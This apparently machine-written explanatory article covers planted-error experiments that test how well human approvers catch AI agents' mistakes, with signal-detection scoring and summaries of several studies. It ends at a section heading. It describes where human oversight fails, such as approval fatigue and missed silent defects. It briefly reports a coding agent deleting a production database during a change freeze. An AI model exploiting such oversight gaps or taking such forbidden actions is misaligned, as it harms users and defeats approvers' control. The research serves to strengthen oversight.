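# Planting known errors to test whether people catch AI agents' mistakes

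## What a planted-error experiment is and where the method comes from

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line. Many agents stop to ask a person for permission before continuing. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to free up space on a server. The agent proposes a command that deletes a folder, on-screen text describes the contents as old log files, and the person clicks "accept" or "reject". If the folder actually holds the only copy of the customer records, clicking "accept" will destroy them.

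A planted-error experiment measures how often approvers, the people who accept or reject an AI agent's work, catch the agent's mistakes. Researchers take samples of the work, make sure some contain a known error, show them to approvers and count the errors they catch.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the EU's AI Act treats human oversight as a main safeguard, and that developers design agents to ask for approval while they run. The three authors doubt that the safeguard is reliable, because users who face one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve. That argument draws on decades of research into automation, but researchers have to measure how often a particular kind of approver fails with a particular agent and a particular screen.

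### Why approval logs are not enough

A log of past approvals can't show how well an approver catches mistakes unless we know which of the accepted actions were faulty. Suppose an agent proposed 1,000 actions, of which the approver accepted 950 and rejected 50. The agent may have made 50 mistakes, and a careful approver rejected exactly those. Or the agent may have made 100 mistakes, and the approver, barely looking, rejected 50 actions at random. About five of those 50 would be faulty by chance, and the other 95 faulty actions would go through. A high approval rate can therefore mean either that a careful approver is checking a good agent or that a careless approver is checking a bad one.

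Incident records fill only a little of the gap. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gathered 695 incidents with deployed agents from two public repositories, keeping only cases where the agent had caused an actual failure or harm. This rule suits their purpose of classifying failures, but it excludes mistakes that an approver stopped before they did any damage. Nor can any repository list accepted mistakes that nobody noticed. Even for the incidents they kept, they found that reports seldom describe approval requirements consistently enough to code. Safety benchmarks for agents do not help either, because they hold the user's role constant and test the model's behaviour.

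Researchers could instead watch approvers at work or ask them how carefully they checked. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) did both. Its 36 participants built small Python functions with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden defect. Participants spent 62% of their time without typing in tasks where they fixed the defect and about 43% in tasks where they missed it, possibly because people who stop typing are reading. Typing speed and mouse movement did not distinguish the two groups of tasks. Confidence was also a poor guide, since in 34 of 43 misses participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers could make these comparisons only because they knew beforehand which code was defective.

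### The experiment in order

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with 214 participants in which each stage of the method is easy to see.

A planted-error experiment begins with a collection of items. Each item is one piece of agent work on which the approver gives one verdict. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, prepared five writing tasks, including a report on product reviews and a tidier version of city-council minutes. Each task had an AI-generated plan of four to six steps and a draft that followed the plan.

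Next, the researchers plant errors in some items and leave others unchanged. Three of the five plans contained exactly one error. The plan for the product reviews had a conceptually wrong step, the plan for the council minutes lacked an essential step, and the plan for summarising a news article had irrelevant steps added. Ghosh and colleagues chose errors that could plausibly come from misreading the task, because participants could have caught a glaring error without evaluating the plan. The other two plans had no errors. Without error-free plans, a participant who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

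Researchers next decide what approvers will see. A live agent would produce something different for every participant, so Ghosh and colleagues fixed the plans and drafts before the study and showed everybody the same ones. In other experiments, researchers also choose at this stage how much of the trace, the record of the agent's steps, reasons and screenshots, to display. When the material is constant and participants are assigned to groups at random, a difference between groups can reasonably be attributed to whatever the researchers varied. Ghosh and colleagues varied the cognitive forcing function, a step in the interface that makes people think about the AI's work before they can proceed.

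Participants gave their decisions by rating how ready the plan and draft were, once before and once after the forcing function, and wrote feedback on any problems they had found. The feedback is useful because people can reject a faulty plan for a reason unrelated to the fault. Finally, the researchers compare the decisions with the known truth.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the design, which is that each type of error appeared in only one task. If participants had missed the absent step more often than the irrelevant ones, the cause might have been the type of error or that they found council minutes less interesting than news.

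Comparing a decision with the truth can give four results:

| | Approver rejects | Approver accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item is faulty | Catch | Miss |
| Item is correct | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The detection rate is the share of faulty items that reviewers catch, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct items that they wrongly flag as faulty. A miss is an instance of overreliance, the usual term in this literature for accepting a wrong AI output. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all reviewed items that are faulty.

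The detection rate and the false alarm rate distinguish the two imaginary approvers. The careful one caught all 50 faulty actions and raised no false alarms, for a detection rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of zero. The careless one caught about 5 of 100 faulty actions and wrongly rejected about 45 of the 900 correct ones. Both rates are therefore about 5%, as you would expect from someone who is not reading the actions.

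Studies differ in what they count as catching an error. Dissanayake and colleagues counted a defect as caught only if the participant both found and repaired it, so they counted it as a miss when someone suspected a problem but could not fix the code. Anyone comparing detection rates across experiments needs to check these rules first.

### Plans, actions and finished results

An approver may review a plan before the agent carries it out, a single action, or a finished result. The three are different jobs.

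A plan is easy to stop because nothing has happened yet, but the approver has to foresee what each step will lead to. Approval also protects people only if the agent then follows the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers assume coding agents will do so. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, every draft followed its plan by design, including the error. Participants could also see the draft when they gave their ratings, so the results are about judging a plan together with its product, which is somewhat easier than judging a plan alone.

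The deleted folder is an example of approving a single action. Each decision is small and quick, and a long session may involve a great many. Whether an action is faulty often depends on its context, since the same delete command can be right for one folder and ruinous for another. An experimenter therefore has to make sure that approvers could have found the relevant facts. Otherwise, a miss could not be attributed to carelessness. A faulty action can also do immediate harm. Wang and colleagues recount how a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. The founder learned of it after the deletion was complete.

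An approver who receives a finished result can run tests and inspect the outcome, but can no longer prevent any damage done along the way. Dissanayake and colleagues studied this case. Each participant completed six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a "silent" defect, such as a failure on an unusual input, that the automatic checks missed. In the last two, the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants needed a passing check before they could hand the work over, and the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome (39%). The gap suggests that how well people handle visible failures is a poor guide to how well they handle silent ones, where a human approver is most needed.

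### Three sources of error

Researchers can insert errors into the items by hand. They then know where each error is and can keep the rest of the item sound, but the errors reflect what a researcher imagines an agent would get wrong. Researchers can also instruct a language model to make a certain kind of mistake. This produces many faulty items quickly, but somebody must then check that each mistake is real and that the model has not damaged the rest of the item.

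Researchers can also give an agent tasks whose right answers they know and select the runs that failed. These runs contain natural errors, meaning mistakes the agent made by itself, which probably most resemble the errors approvers see at work. But the study can only include failures that an expert or a test has already recognised, which biases the selection and may leave out the subtlest errors. Errors from all three sources count as planted errors because the researchers know about the mistake and the approver has to find it.

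### Seeded bugs and doctored manuscripts

The method is much older than AI agents. Software engineers call it error seeding or fault seeding. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013), a set of university teaching notes, describes the basic version, in which someone deliberately puts faults into a program without telling the testers and uses the share they find to measure how effective the testing is. *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software*, a 1981 survey by the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), traces the method's statistics to a 1972 report by Harlan Mills of IBM.

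Mills seeded errors to estimate how many original ones a program contained. If testers find seeded and original errors at the same rate, the share of seeded errors they find allows such an estimate. Mutation analysis, which the NIST survey also describes, evaluates the tests instead. Programmers make small changes to single statements to find out whether a set of tests can detect them. In the early 1970s Gerald Weinberg, a writer on the psychology of programming, proposed secretly planting random errors to train, motivate and evaluate programmers. He took the idea from radar rooms, where operators watched a screen for hours waiting for very rare events. Artificial aircraft kept them alert and gave their superiors a running measure of each operator's performance. Of these older uses, the radar room is the closest to the situation of an approver who sits through a long run of harmless requests.

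Mills's estimate assumes that planted errors are about as hard to find as natural ones. Experiments with agents depend on the same assumption when anyone applies their results to real work. The NIST survey states this condition and mentions one attempt to meet it, Robert Tausworthe's suggestion to choose at random which lines to corrupt. Random selection keeps the experimenter's preferences from affecting where the errors go, but it does not guarantee that they resemble the errors programmers make.

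Another precedent comes from medical journals. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to the journal's reviewers. The 221 reviewers who returned a report commented on about two of the weaknesses each. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed that number.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) later tested 607 *BMJ* reviewers on three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors inserted. Reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly three in ten. The researchers had randomly assigned them to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training, and the training had only a slight effect.

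The three-in-ten figure probably understates how well reviewers protected the journal. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection and has little reason to look for the other eight. Schroter and colleagues report that reviewers who did not reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often spotted biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the rejecting reviewers named it, against fewer than 40% of the others. So some reviewers correctly rejected a paper without naming even this error, and others named it but did not reject. Studies of AI agents avoid part of this problem when they plant only one error in each item, because a reviewer who stops after finding it misses no other planted error.

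All three papers in the 2008 trial contained planted errors. Reviewers had no sound paper to reject by mistake, so the number of errors they found cannot distinguish a discerning reviewer from one who complains about everything.

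## Scoring the approver: catches, misses and false alarms

A detection rate reported by itself has the same weakness as the *BMJ* trial, because an approver who rejects every action gets a perfect score even though the agent never gets to do anything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, warns that counting only caught errors rewards suspicion. It recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that people who doubt everything lose points.

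Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can hide an approver's failure to catch errors. If 5 of 100 actions are faulty, someone who approves all 100 without looking is 95% accurate. Higher accuracy on correct items can also hide lower accuracy on faulty ones. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared raters with and without AI assistance, and found that assisted raters were more accurate on safe agent plans but less accurate on unsafe ones.

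Researchers therefore need to interpret the detection rate and the false alarm rate together. Most use signal detection theory to do this, which David Green and John Swets set out for psychologists in a 1966 book. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task.

### Separating ability from caution

Suppose each item gives the approver an impression of how wrong it looks, which we can place on a line from "nothing odd" on the left to "plainly broken" on the right. Correct items mostly land towards the left, and faulty items land further right on average. The two groups form overlapping bell curves, because a correct delete command can look alarming and a subtle fault can look harmless. The approver picks a threshold on the line and rejects everything to the right of it.

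Approvers can differ in sensitivity and in criterion. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves.

Nobody can observe the curves, but d' and c can be calculated from the two rates. The calculation uses the function z, which converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. z(p) is the point with a share p of the area under the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is about −1.

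Now put the centre of the correct items at 0, the centre of the faulty items at d' and the threshold at k. The false alarm rate is the share of the correct curve beyond k, which makes z(false alarm rate) equal to −k. The detection rate is the share of the faulty curve beyond k, which makes z(detection rate) equal to d' − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k:

d' = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

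The midpoint between the curves is at d'/2, so the threshold lies k − d'/2 away from it. In terms of the two rates, that distance is:

c = −½[z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A c of zero means that the approver favours neither verdict. A positive c means that they want more evidence before rejecting and so lean towards acceptance, and a negative c means that they lean towards rejection. The careless approver in the earlier example, who rejected about 5% of both faulty and correct actions, has a c of 1.64. Someone who rejects 95% of both has a c of −1.64. Both approvers have a d' of 0, which means that they can't tell faulty actions from correct ones.

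The derivation assumes that both curves have the same width (equal variance). Planted errors can easily break this assumption. If some are obvious and others almost invisible, the faulty items spread out more than the correct ones, and the calculated d' then depends partly on where the approver set the threshold. Researchers can check the assumption by asking approvers for a graded rating instead of a yes or no, because each point on the rating scale then serves as a separate threshold.

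Perfect scores cause a different problem, since z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds one half to the number of catches and one to the number of faulty items, and likewise one half to the number of false alarms and one to the number of correct items. This keeps d' finite but makes it depend on the length of the test. An approver who judges five faulty and five correct items without a mistake gets a d' of 2.8, while one who judges fifty of each without a mistake gets 4.7.

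An experiment with AI overseers shows why it is useful to measure d' and c separately. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. When the recommendation came with a long account of how carefully an assistant had checked it, the models' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. They still caught nearly every error, but their false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. c moved from −0.94 to −1.58, while d' stayed around 2.5. The d' figures are rough because the models missed only about four of 285 faulty recommendations even without the account, but the shift towards rejection is clear. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) also uses d' and c, and shows that people can perform equally well with two kinds of AI help while applying different thresholds.

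### Experts checking an AI panel

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports a planted-error experiment in enough detail to calculate both measures. The system is a panel of three language-model agents that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten criteria by themselves. In a second round, they saw the panel's score and reasons for each of the 120 judgements, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. In the instructions, the researchers warned that the panel could be wrong but did not mention that they had altered some of its scores.

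Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores so that each differed from the panel's real score by at least two points. They dropped eight from the analysis because the experts had no clear consensus or because the error was impossible to spot from the video alone. Of the remaining 26, nine were too generous and 17 too harsh. For comparison, they used 80 unaltered scores that lay within one point of a reference score. They counted an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a catch if the score was a planted error and as a false alarm if the score was correct.

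The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores. Since z(44%) is −0.15 and z(10%) is −1.28, d' is about 1.13, which indicates moderate ability, and c is about 0.72, which indicates a strong leaning towards acceptance. With the same ability and a neutral threshold, the experts would have caught about 71% of the errors but raised false alarms on 29% of the correct scores. Whether they should have been more suspicious depends on how common errors are and how serious the consequences of a miss and a false alarm are.

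Experts caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. There were only nine and 17 of these planted errors, respectively, so the gap may reflect the particular videos and criteria. Catches seem to depend more on the size of the error, with the rate rising from 29% for errors of two points to 41% for three and 55% for four. This also suggests that the planted errors varied more than the equal-variance model assumes.

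The d' of 1.13 probably understates what a typical expert could do, because it comes from rates pooled over twelve people. For example, a suspicious approver who catches 98% of errors with 50% false alarms and a trusting one who catches 50% with 2% false alarms each have a d' of about 2. Averaging their rates gives 74% and 26%, which corresponds to a d' of only 1.28. With enough items per person, it is better to calculate d' for each approver and then average the results.

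Dong and colleagues summarise detection by the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from one end of the rating scale to the other. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted error got a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The experts' AUC was 0.77, close to the 0.79 that a d' of 1.13 implies under the equal-variance model.

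One researcher had set the reference scores after reading the panel's comments, which could have biased the scores towards the AI. But the AUC stayed at 0.77 or 0.78 when Dong and colleagues replaced them with each of four summaries of the experts' first-round ratings.

They take the AUC as evidence that experts use the panel critically instead of accepting its scores wholesale. That is a fair conclusion about experts' ability, but the AUC is less reassuring about how many errors they would stop, because it covers every possible threshold and approvers act on only one. At the cut-off used for counting catches, 56% of the planted errors got through.

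### Suspecting, rejecting, naming and repairing

The experts in the EduPanel study could also act on their doubts by revising their own scores, but they rarely did. They revised their score in 21% of the cases where the panel's score was a planted error and in 17% of the cases where it was correct. Counting revisions as detections would lower d' from 1.13 to 0.15.

The experts had scored every video before seeing the panel's opinion, so an expert who had given a 4 and disagreed with the panel's 1 had no reason to change anything. An unchanged score can therefore be the right response to a bad suggestion, and it doesn't show that the expert saw the error and ignored it. An unchanged score would mean something else if the panel's score took effect unless the expert overrode it, which is closer to how people approve an agent's actions.

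Experiments count detection at several levels. The approver may suspect that something is wrong, reject the item, name the actual fault or repair it. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in the 71 tasks where the coding agent had left a silent defect, and their counts show how much the choice of level matters:

| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
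| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 | 92% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 | 42% |
| Repaired the defect (including two repairs by another route) | 28 | 39% |

This study required a repair for oversight to count, and reported 39%. If it had counted checking as oversight, it could have reported 92%. Most of the gap arises early, when people check the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a member's charges. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance would not have been zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant.

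Requiring the approver to name the fault guards against counting lucky catches. Ghosh and colleagues did this by comparing participants' written feedback with the planted error. Chen and colleagues checked whether each rejection of a faulty recommendation cited the requirement it broke, and 98% did. So their AI overseers weren't catching errors by accident, although they also rejected a great deal of correct work.

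A false alarm must be defined at the same level as a catch. If a catch means correcting an error, a false alarm means changing something that was right, which is how *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines it. A study that reports how often people corrected errors but not how often they changed correct work provides only a detection rate.

Which level to use depends on what the approval is for. If a rejection stops an agent from deleting a folder, the records in it are safe even if the approver objected for a silly reason. But an approver who must hand over working code needs more than a vague suspicion that something is wrong.

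### Scoring "not enough information"

Sometimes the evidence doesn't let an approver tell whether an agent is right. In one study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people whether a web-browsing agent's answers were correct and let them choose yes, no or "Insufficient information to confirm". They had planned to mark every response right or wrong. During the study, they noticed that "insufficient" was a valid reading of the evidence for several tasks, and the first author decided before the analysis where to accept it. It would be safer to decide this before any participant starts, so that the responses can't influence the marking.

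Another solution is to keep such answers out of the calculation. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study in which participants judged whether their teammates were AI or human, reports the "Not sure" answers separately and counts them as neither verdict. That is transparent, but it can flatter people. Suppose an approver sees 100 faulty and 100 correct items. They reject 40 of the faulty ones and 10 of the correct ones, and answer "not sure" to 20 of each:

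| Treatment of "not sure" | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts as a rejection | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Counts as an acceptance | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Left out | 50% | 12.5% | 1.15 | 0.58 |

Discarding "not sure" answers makes the approver look most able, because it removes the items they found hardest. For an approval step, it is sensible to score these answers by what the agent does while the approver is unsure. "Not sure" counts as a rejection if the agent waits and as an acceptance if it carries on. Reporting the raw counts as well lets readers apply a different rule.

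### How uncertain the rates are

A detection rate from a study is an estimate. For a rate p from n independent judgements, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of p. For the 28 repairs in 71 tasks, the interval runs from about 28% to 51%.

That calculation treats the 71 tasks as independent, but they came from 36 people who mostly did two each. If some people catch everything and others nothing, a second judgement from the same person adds little. This seems to have been a minor problem here, since 16 participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, close to the 17 or so expected if each person's two results were unrelated. Skill did matter to some extent, since self-rated beginners repaired 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but these groups contained only six and seven people.

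The tasks differed far more, with participants repairing the defect in 75% of attempts at the easiest of the six and 8% at the hardest. Dissanayake and colleagues had not foreseen this spread in their pilot. If they had written six functions more like the easiest one, their headline figure would have been much higher. Recruiting more participants would give a more precise rate for these six defects, but a study needs more defects to show how well people catch silent defects in general.

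When judgements share an item or a person, statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements in each group and ρ is the correlation between judgements in the same group. The EduPanel study has 312 judgements of planted errors, which would give its 44% a margin of about 5.5 points if they were independent. But twelve experts judged each of the 26 errors. If judgements of the same error had a correlation of 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the divisor would be 3.2. The 312 judgements would then be equivalent to about 98 independent ones, and the margin would be about 10 points. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of AI coding agents that made 125 runs on 25 defective code changes, also found wider intervals after adjusting for the reuse of those changes.

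Dong and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their AUC by resampling. They drew 12 videos at random from their 12, allowing repeats, and recalculated the AUC. Doing this 5,000 times gave an interval of 0.74 to 0.80. They acknowledge that 12 videos are too few for the method to be well calibrated. Every resample also used the same 12 experts, so the interval does not account for how the result might vary with different experts.

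A mixed-effects model can allow for differences between people and between items by giving each its own baseline, but its results need checking against the raw figures. In the raw figures from Ghosh and colleagues, participants whom the interface had asked about the plan's hidden assumptions gave the most accurate feedback of any group. In their mixed-effects model, the same prompt roughly halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no prompt. The model also has people doing better on faulty plans than on sound ones, while the raw figures show the opposite. Adjusting for individual differences would not normally reverse both results. One possible explanation is that the model had right and wrong answers coded the other way round, but the paper does not discuss the conflict, and neither result is reliable until somebody resolves it.

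### What twelve participants can establish

In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve people each check eight of the agent's answers, four with the ordinary display of its work and four with a new one. Half the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the new one.

The counts behind those percentages are small. Each display produced 48 verdicts, 24 of them on wrong answers. The published results imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy differed only because participants raised two false alarms with the ordinary display and none with the new one. With the log-linear correction, those two verdicts raise d' from 1.4 to 2.2, which would look like a striking improvement to anyone who saw only the d' values.

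Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues avoid that mistake by acknowledging that their study has little statistical power and reporting the effect on accuracy as 0.18 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94. "No meaningful effect" here means that the study could not find one, since the new display could have moderately reduced accuracy or greatly improved it.

A sample this small can show that a problem exists. Thirteen catches in 24 gives an interval of roughly 35% to 72% for the catch rate, so we can rule out that people like these reliably notice when these answers are wrong. Comparing two displays is much harder, because when people catch about half the errors, 24 verdicts per display leave a margin of about 28 points either way on the difference. Cutting that margin to 10 points would take about 190 verdicts on wrong answers per display, which means 96 participants instead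 of twelve, all still judging the same four wrong answers.

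## Choosing and building the errors

A study's detection rate depends on which errors the researchers plant, however many people take part. In a browser game about approving a coding agent's commands, players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands but missed one ordinary-looking command 64.7% of the time, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The players had chosen to play and were racing a clock, so we can't infer from either figure how well approvers do at work. But both figures come from the same pool of players under the same rules, so the gap must come mostly from the commands.

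Designers choose what kind of error to plant, how visible, serious and plausible to make it, where in the task to put it, and whether it carries over into later steps.

### Four ways for a plan to be wrong

Ghosh and colleagues define four kinds of plan error. The examples here apply them to a plan for clearing old files from a server:

| Kind of error | What is wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
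| Missing step | The plan leaves out something essential | The agent never checks that a backup exists |
| Incorrect step | A step is logically flawed or unsuited to the task | The agent picks files to delete by size instead of age |
| Irrelevant steps ("over-planning") | The plan includes unnecessary work | The agent renames the files before deleting them |
| Misordered steps | The steps come in an illogical or inefficient order | The agent deletes the files and then checks the backup |

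They chose these categories because earlier research had found language models making each kind of mistake, although nobody had published a complete list of plan errors. To produce the faulty plans, they told OpenAI's GPT-4o which type of error to include and then inspected the results by hand. The experiment used only the first three kinds, so it provides no evidence about misordered steps.

Approvers can see an incorrect or irrelevant step on the screen, but to notice a missing step they must already know what the plan should contain. To catch a misordered step, they must work out which steps depend on which. We might therefore expect people to overlook missing steps most often, but Ghosh and colleagues can't test this because they put each kind of error in a different task.

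A researcher could rotate the errors across tasks so that no kind of error is tied to a particular task. With five tasks, the researcher could write five versions of each task's plan, one sound and four that each contain a different kind of error. Each participant would see every task once and every version once, and different groups would get different pairings. If people then failed to notice missing steps more often than irrelevant ones, the choice of task could not explain the difference.

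The four kinds of error also tend to differ in severity. Renaming files before deleting them wastes a minute, while deleting them before checking the backup may destroy the only copy. A plain detection rate gives both errors the same weight, so an approver could catch nine trivial errors, miss one disastrous one and score 90%. The *BMJ* study avoided this by counting major and minor errors separately. Mild errors are also harder to score, because an approver may notice that a plan is slightly inefficient and sensibly accept it anyway, which a strict scorer would record as a miss.

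### Keeping the draft consistent with the plan

In Ghosh and colleagues' study, the drafts always matched their plans. The researchers acknowledge that a real agent can make a mistake while carrying out a good plan or happen to repair a bad one, but they left those cases out to keep the participants' judging task simpler.

The consistency also makes the answers easier to score. Participants gave one readiness rating for the plan and draft together, so a consistent pair has a single correct verdict. If a sound plan had come with a faulty draft, a "not ready" rating would have been right about the draft but wrong about the plan. If a faulty plan had come with a good draft, someone who accepted the pair would have missed an error but still ended up with usable work.

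The results apply only to errors that carry through from the plan to the product, so they can't be used to estimate how often people would approve a sensible plan and then fail to notice that the agent had departed from it.

### Six silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues varied how visible the errors were while keeping the task the same. They wrote correct, silently defective and blatantly defective versions of each of six functions for a fictional gym. A blatant defect, such as returning nothing, made the automatic checks fail. The researchers rotated the versions among the 36 programmers so that each function appeared in all three forms.

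The overall result, 28 repairs in 71 silent-defect tasks, combines six very different rates:

| What the function should do | Silent defect | What exposes it | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merge overlapping class times in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | One class starting exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from every class after their first | A member who attends two classes | 3 of 12 (25%) |
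| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | Readings listed out of time order | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Queue members from waiting-list requests | Keeps a member's first request listed, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capitals | Treats capitals as different again when sorting | The tags "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 (50%) |
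| Total each member's charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 (75%) |

All six defects are silent, meaning they passed the checks, but some are harder to find than others. The hardest is a single comparison that uses "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than". Testing two classes that clearly overlap gives the right answer, and joining two classes that touch may even look intended. The easiest defect involves refunds, which the function is explicitly supposed to handle, so a tester is likely to try one.

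Those explanations are guesses, because each function had only one silent defect. But the machine-status and waiting-list defects are nearly the same mistake, keeping the first record in the list instead of checking the times. Participants repaired them at similar rates, 33% and 45%, as we would expect if the kind of defect mattered more than the function around it. Two groups of about twelve are too small to establish that.

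Participants' confidence, which was high in 79% of misses, did not reflect how hard the defects were either. It averaged 4.08 out of 5 for the class-times function, where only one in twelve participants repaired the defect, and 3.83 for the tags function, where half did.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost a point higher on the one they caught. People seem to have known roughly how thoroughly they had checked without knowing whether they had looked in the right place.

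Participants also spent longer on the defects they caught, an average of 10.8 minutes against 5.8 for those they missed. Part of the extra time was a result of the catch, because anyone who recognised a defect then had to repair it and test the repair. The difference therefore doesn't show that more time would have turned the misses into catches. The functions that took longest also didn't have the best results. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class-times function and 6.1 on the refunds function, where they did far better.

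### What comes just before the error

An error's position in a session might also matter, because an earlier event can put the approver on guard. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom recalled that discovering an invented citation "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, they looked for the same effect after a blatant defect. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between.

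The contrast is striking, but the evidence for it is weak. The 24 tasks came from twelve people and the 11 from only six. The two groups also covered mostly different functions, sharing only the machine-status and waiting-list ones. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each function, but they had to estimate that difficulty from about a dozen attempts. With one more repair among the 11, the probability of a gap at least as large arising by chance would have risen from about 3% to about 14% in a simple test of the two counts.

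There is even less evidence that the blatant defect made people more alert. Participants repaired 39% of the silent defects they met before a blatant one and 50% of those they met immediately afterwards, a small rise that chance could easily explain. Most of the contrast comes from the single repair in 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive and recommend larger studies that vary the timing of the warning independently of everything else.

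A clearer change came halfway through the study. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, their repair rate rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make an extra check, but the share who checked something relevant to the requirements rose from 50% to 63%. One participant said the feedback had suggested there "might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped. Either way, the detection rate will depend on whether a designer puts all the hard errors before or after the feedback.

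### Hazards in the agent's surroundings

Researchers can also leave the agent's work alone and plant the hazard in the agent's environment. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. They built 16 mock websites for shopping, social media and video streaming and put one dark pattern in each. For example, one site had a pre-ticked box that shared the user's data, and another added an extra item to the shopping basket.

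A live agent might fall for a planted trap in one run and avoid it in the next, so Tang and colleagues used recordings of Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites. The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised recordings of Operator doing the other eight. The researchers counted letting the video play as approval and skipping it as disagreement. They did not tell participants that the study was about dark patterns.

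On average across the 16 patterns, participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time on their own and 85% of the time when supervising. Tang and colleagues write that supervision reduced the risk in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their detailed results show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. In the four without change, participants avoided the manipulation every time in both conditions. Each rate comes from only ten to twelve people.

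Much of the improvement may be due to the agent. Tang and colleagues had earlier tested Operator without a supervisor, and it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, supervisors could get the right result in 11 tasks by letting the video play. Their own judgement mattered most in the other five, which involved pre-ticked boxes, confusing consent questions, requests for personal data, unnecessary registration and buried terms. Supervision did help in these tasks. The published percentages imply that supervisors avoided the manipulation in 29 of 55 cases (53%), compared with 18 of 55 (33%) for people working alone.

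Even the 53% is not a detection rate, because participants could avoid a dark pattern without noticing it. They often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and any such stop counted as avoidance. They reported noticing slightly fewer dark patterns when supervising the agent than when working alone. Like the *BMJ* trial, the study had no clean items, so it could not measure a false alarm rate.

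### On and off the agent's path

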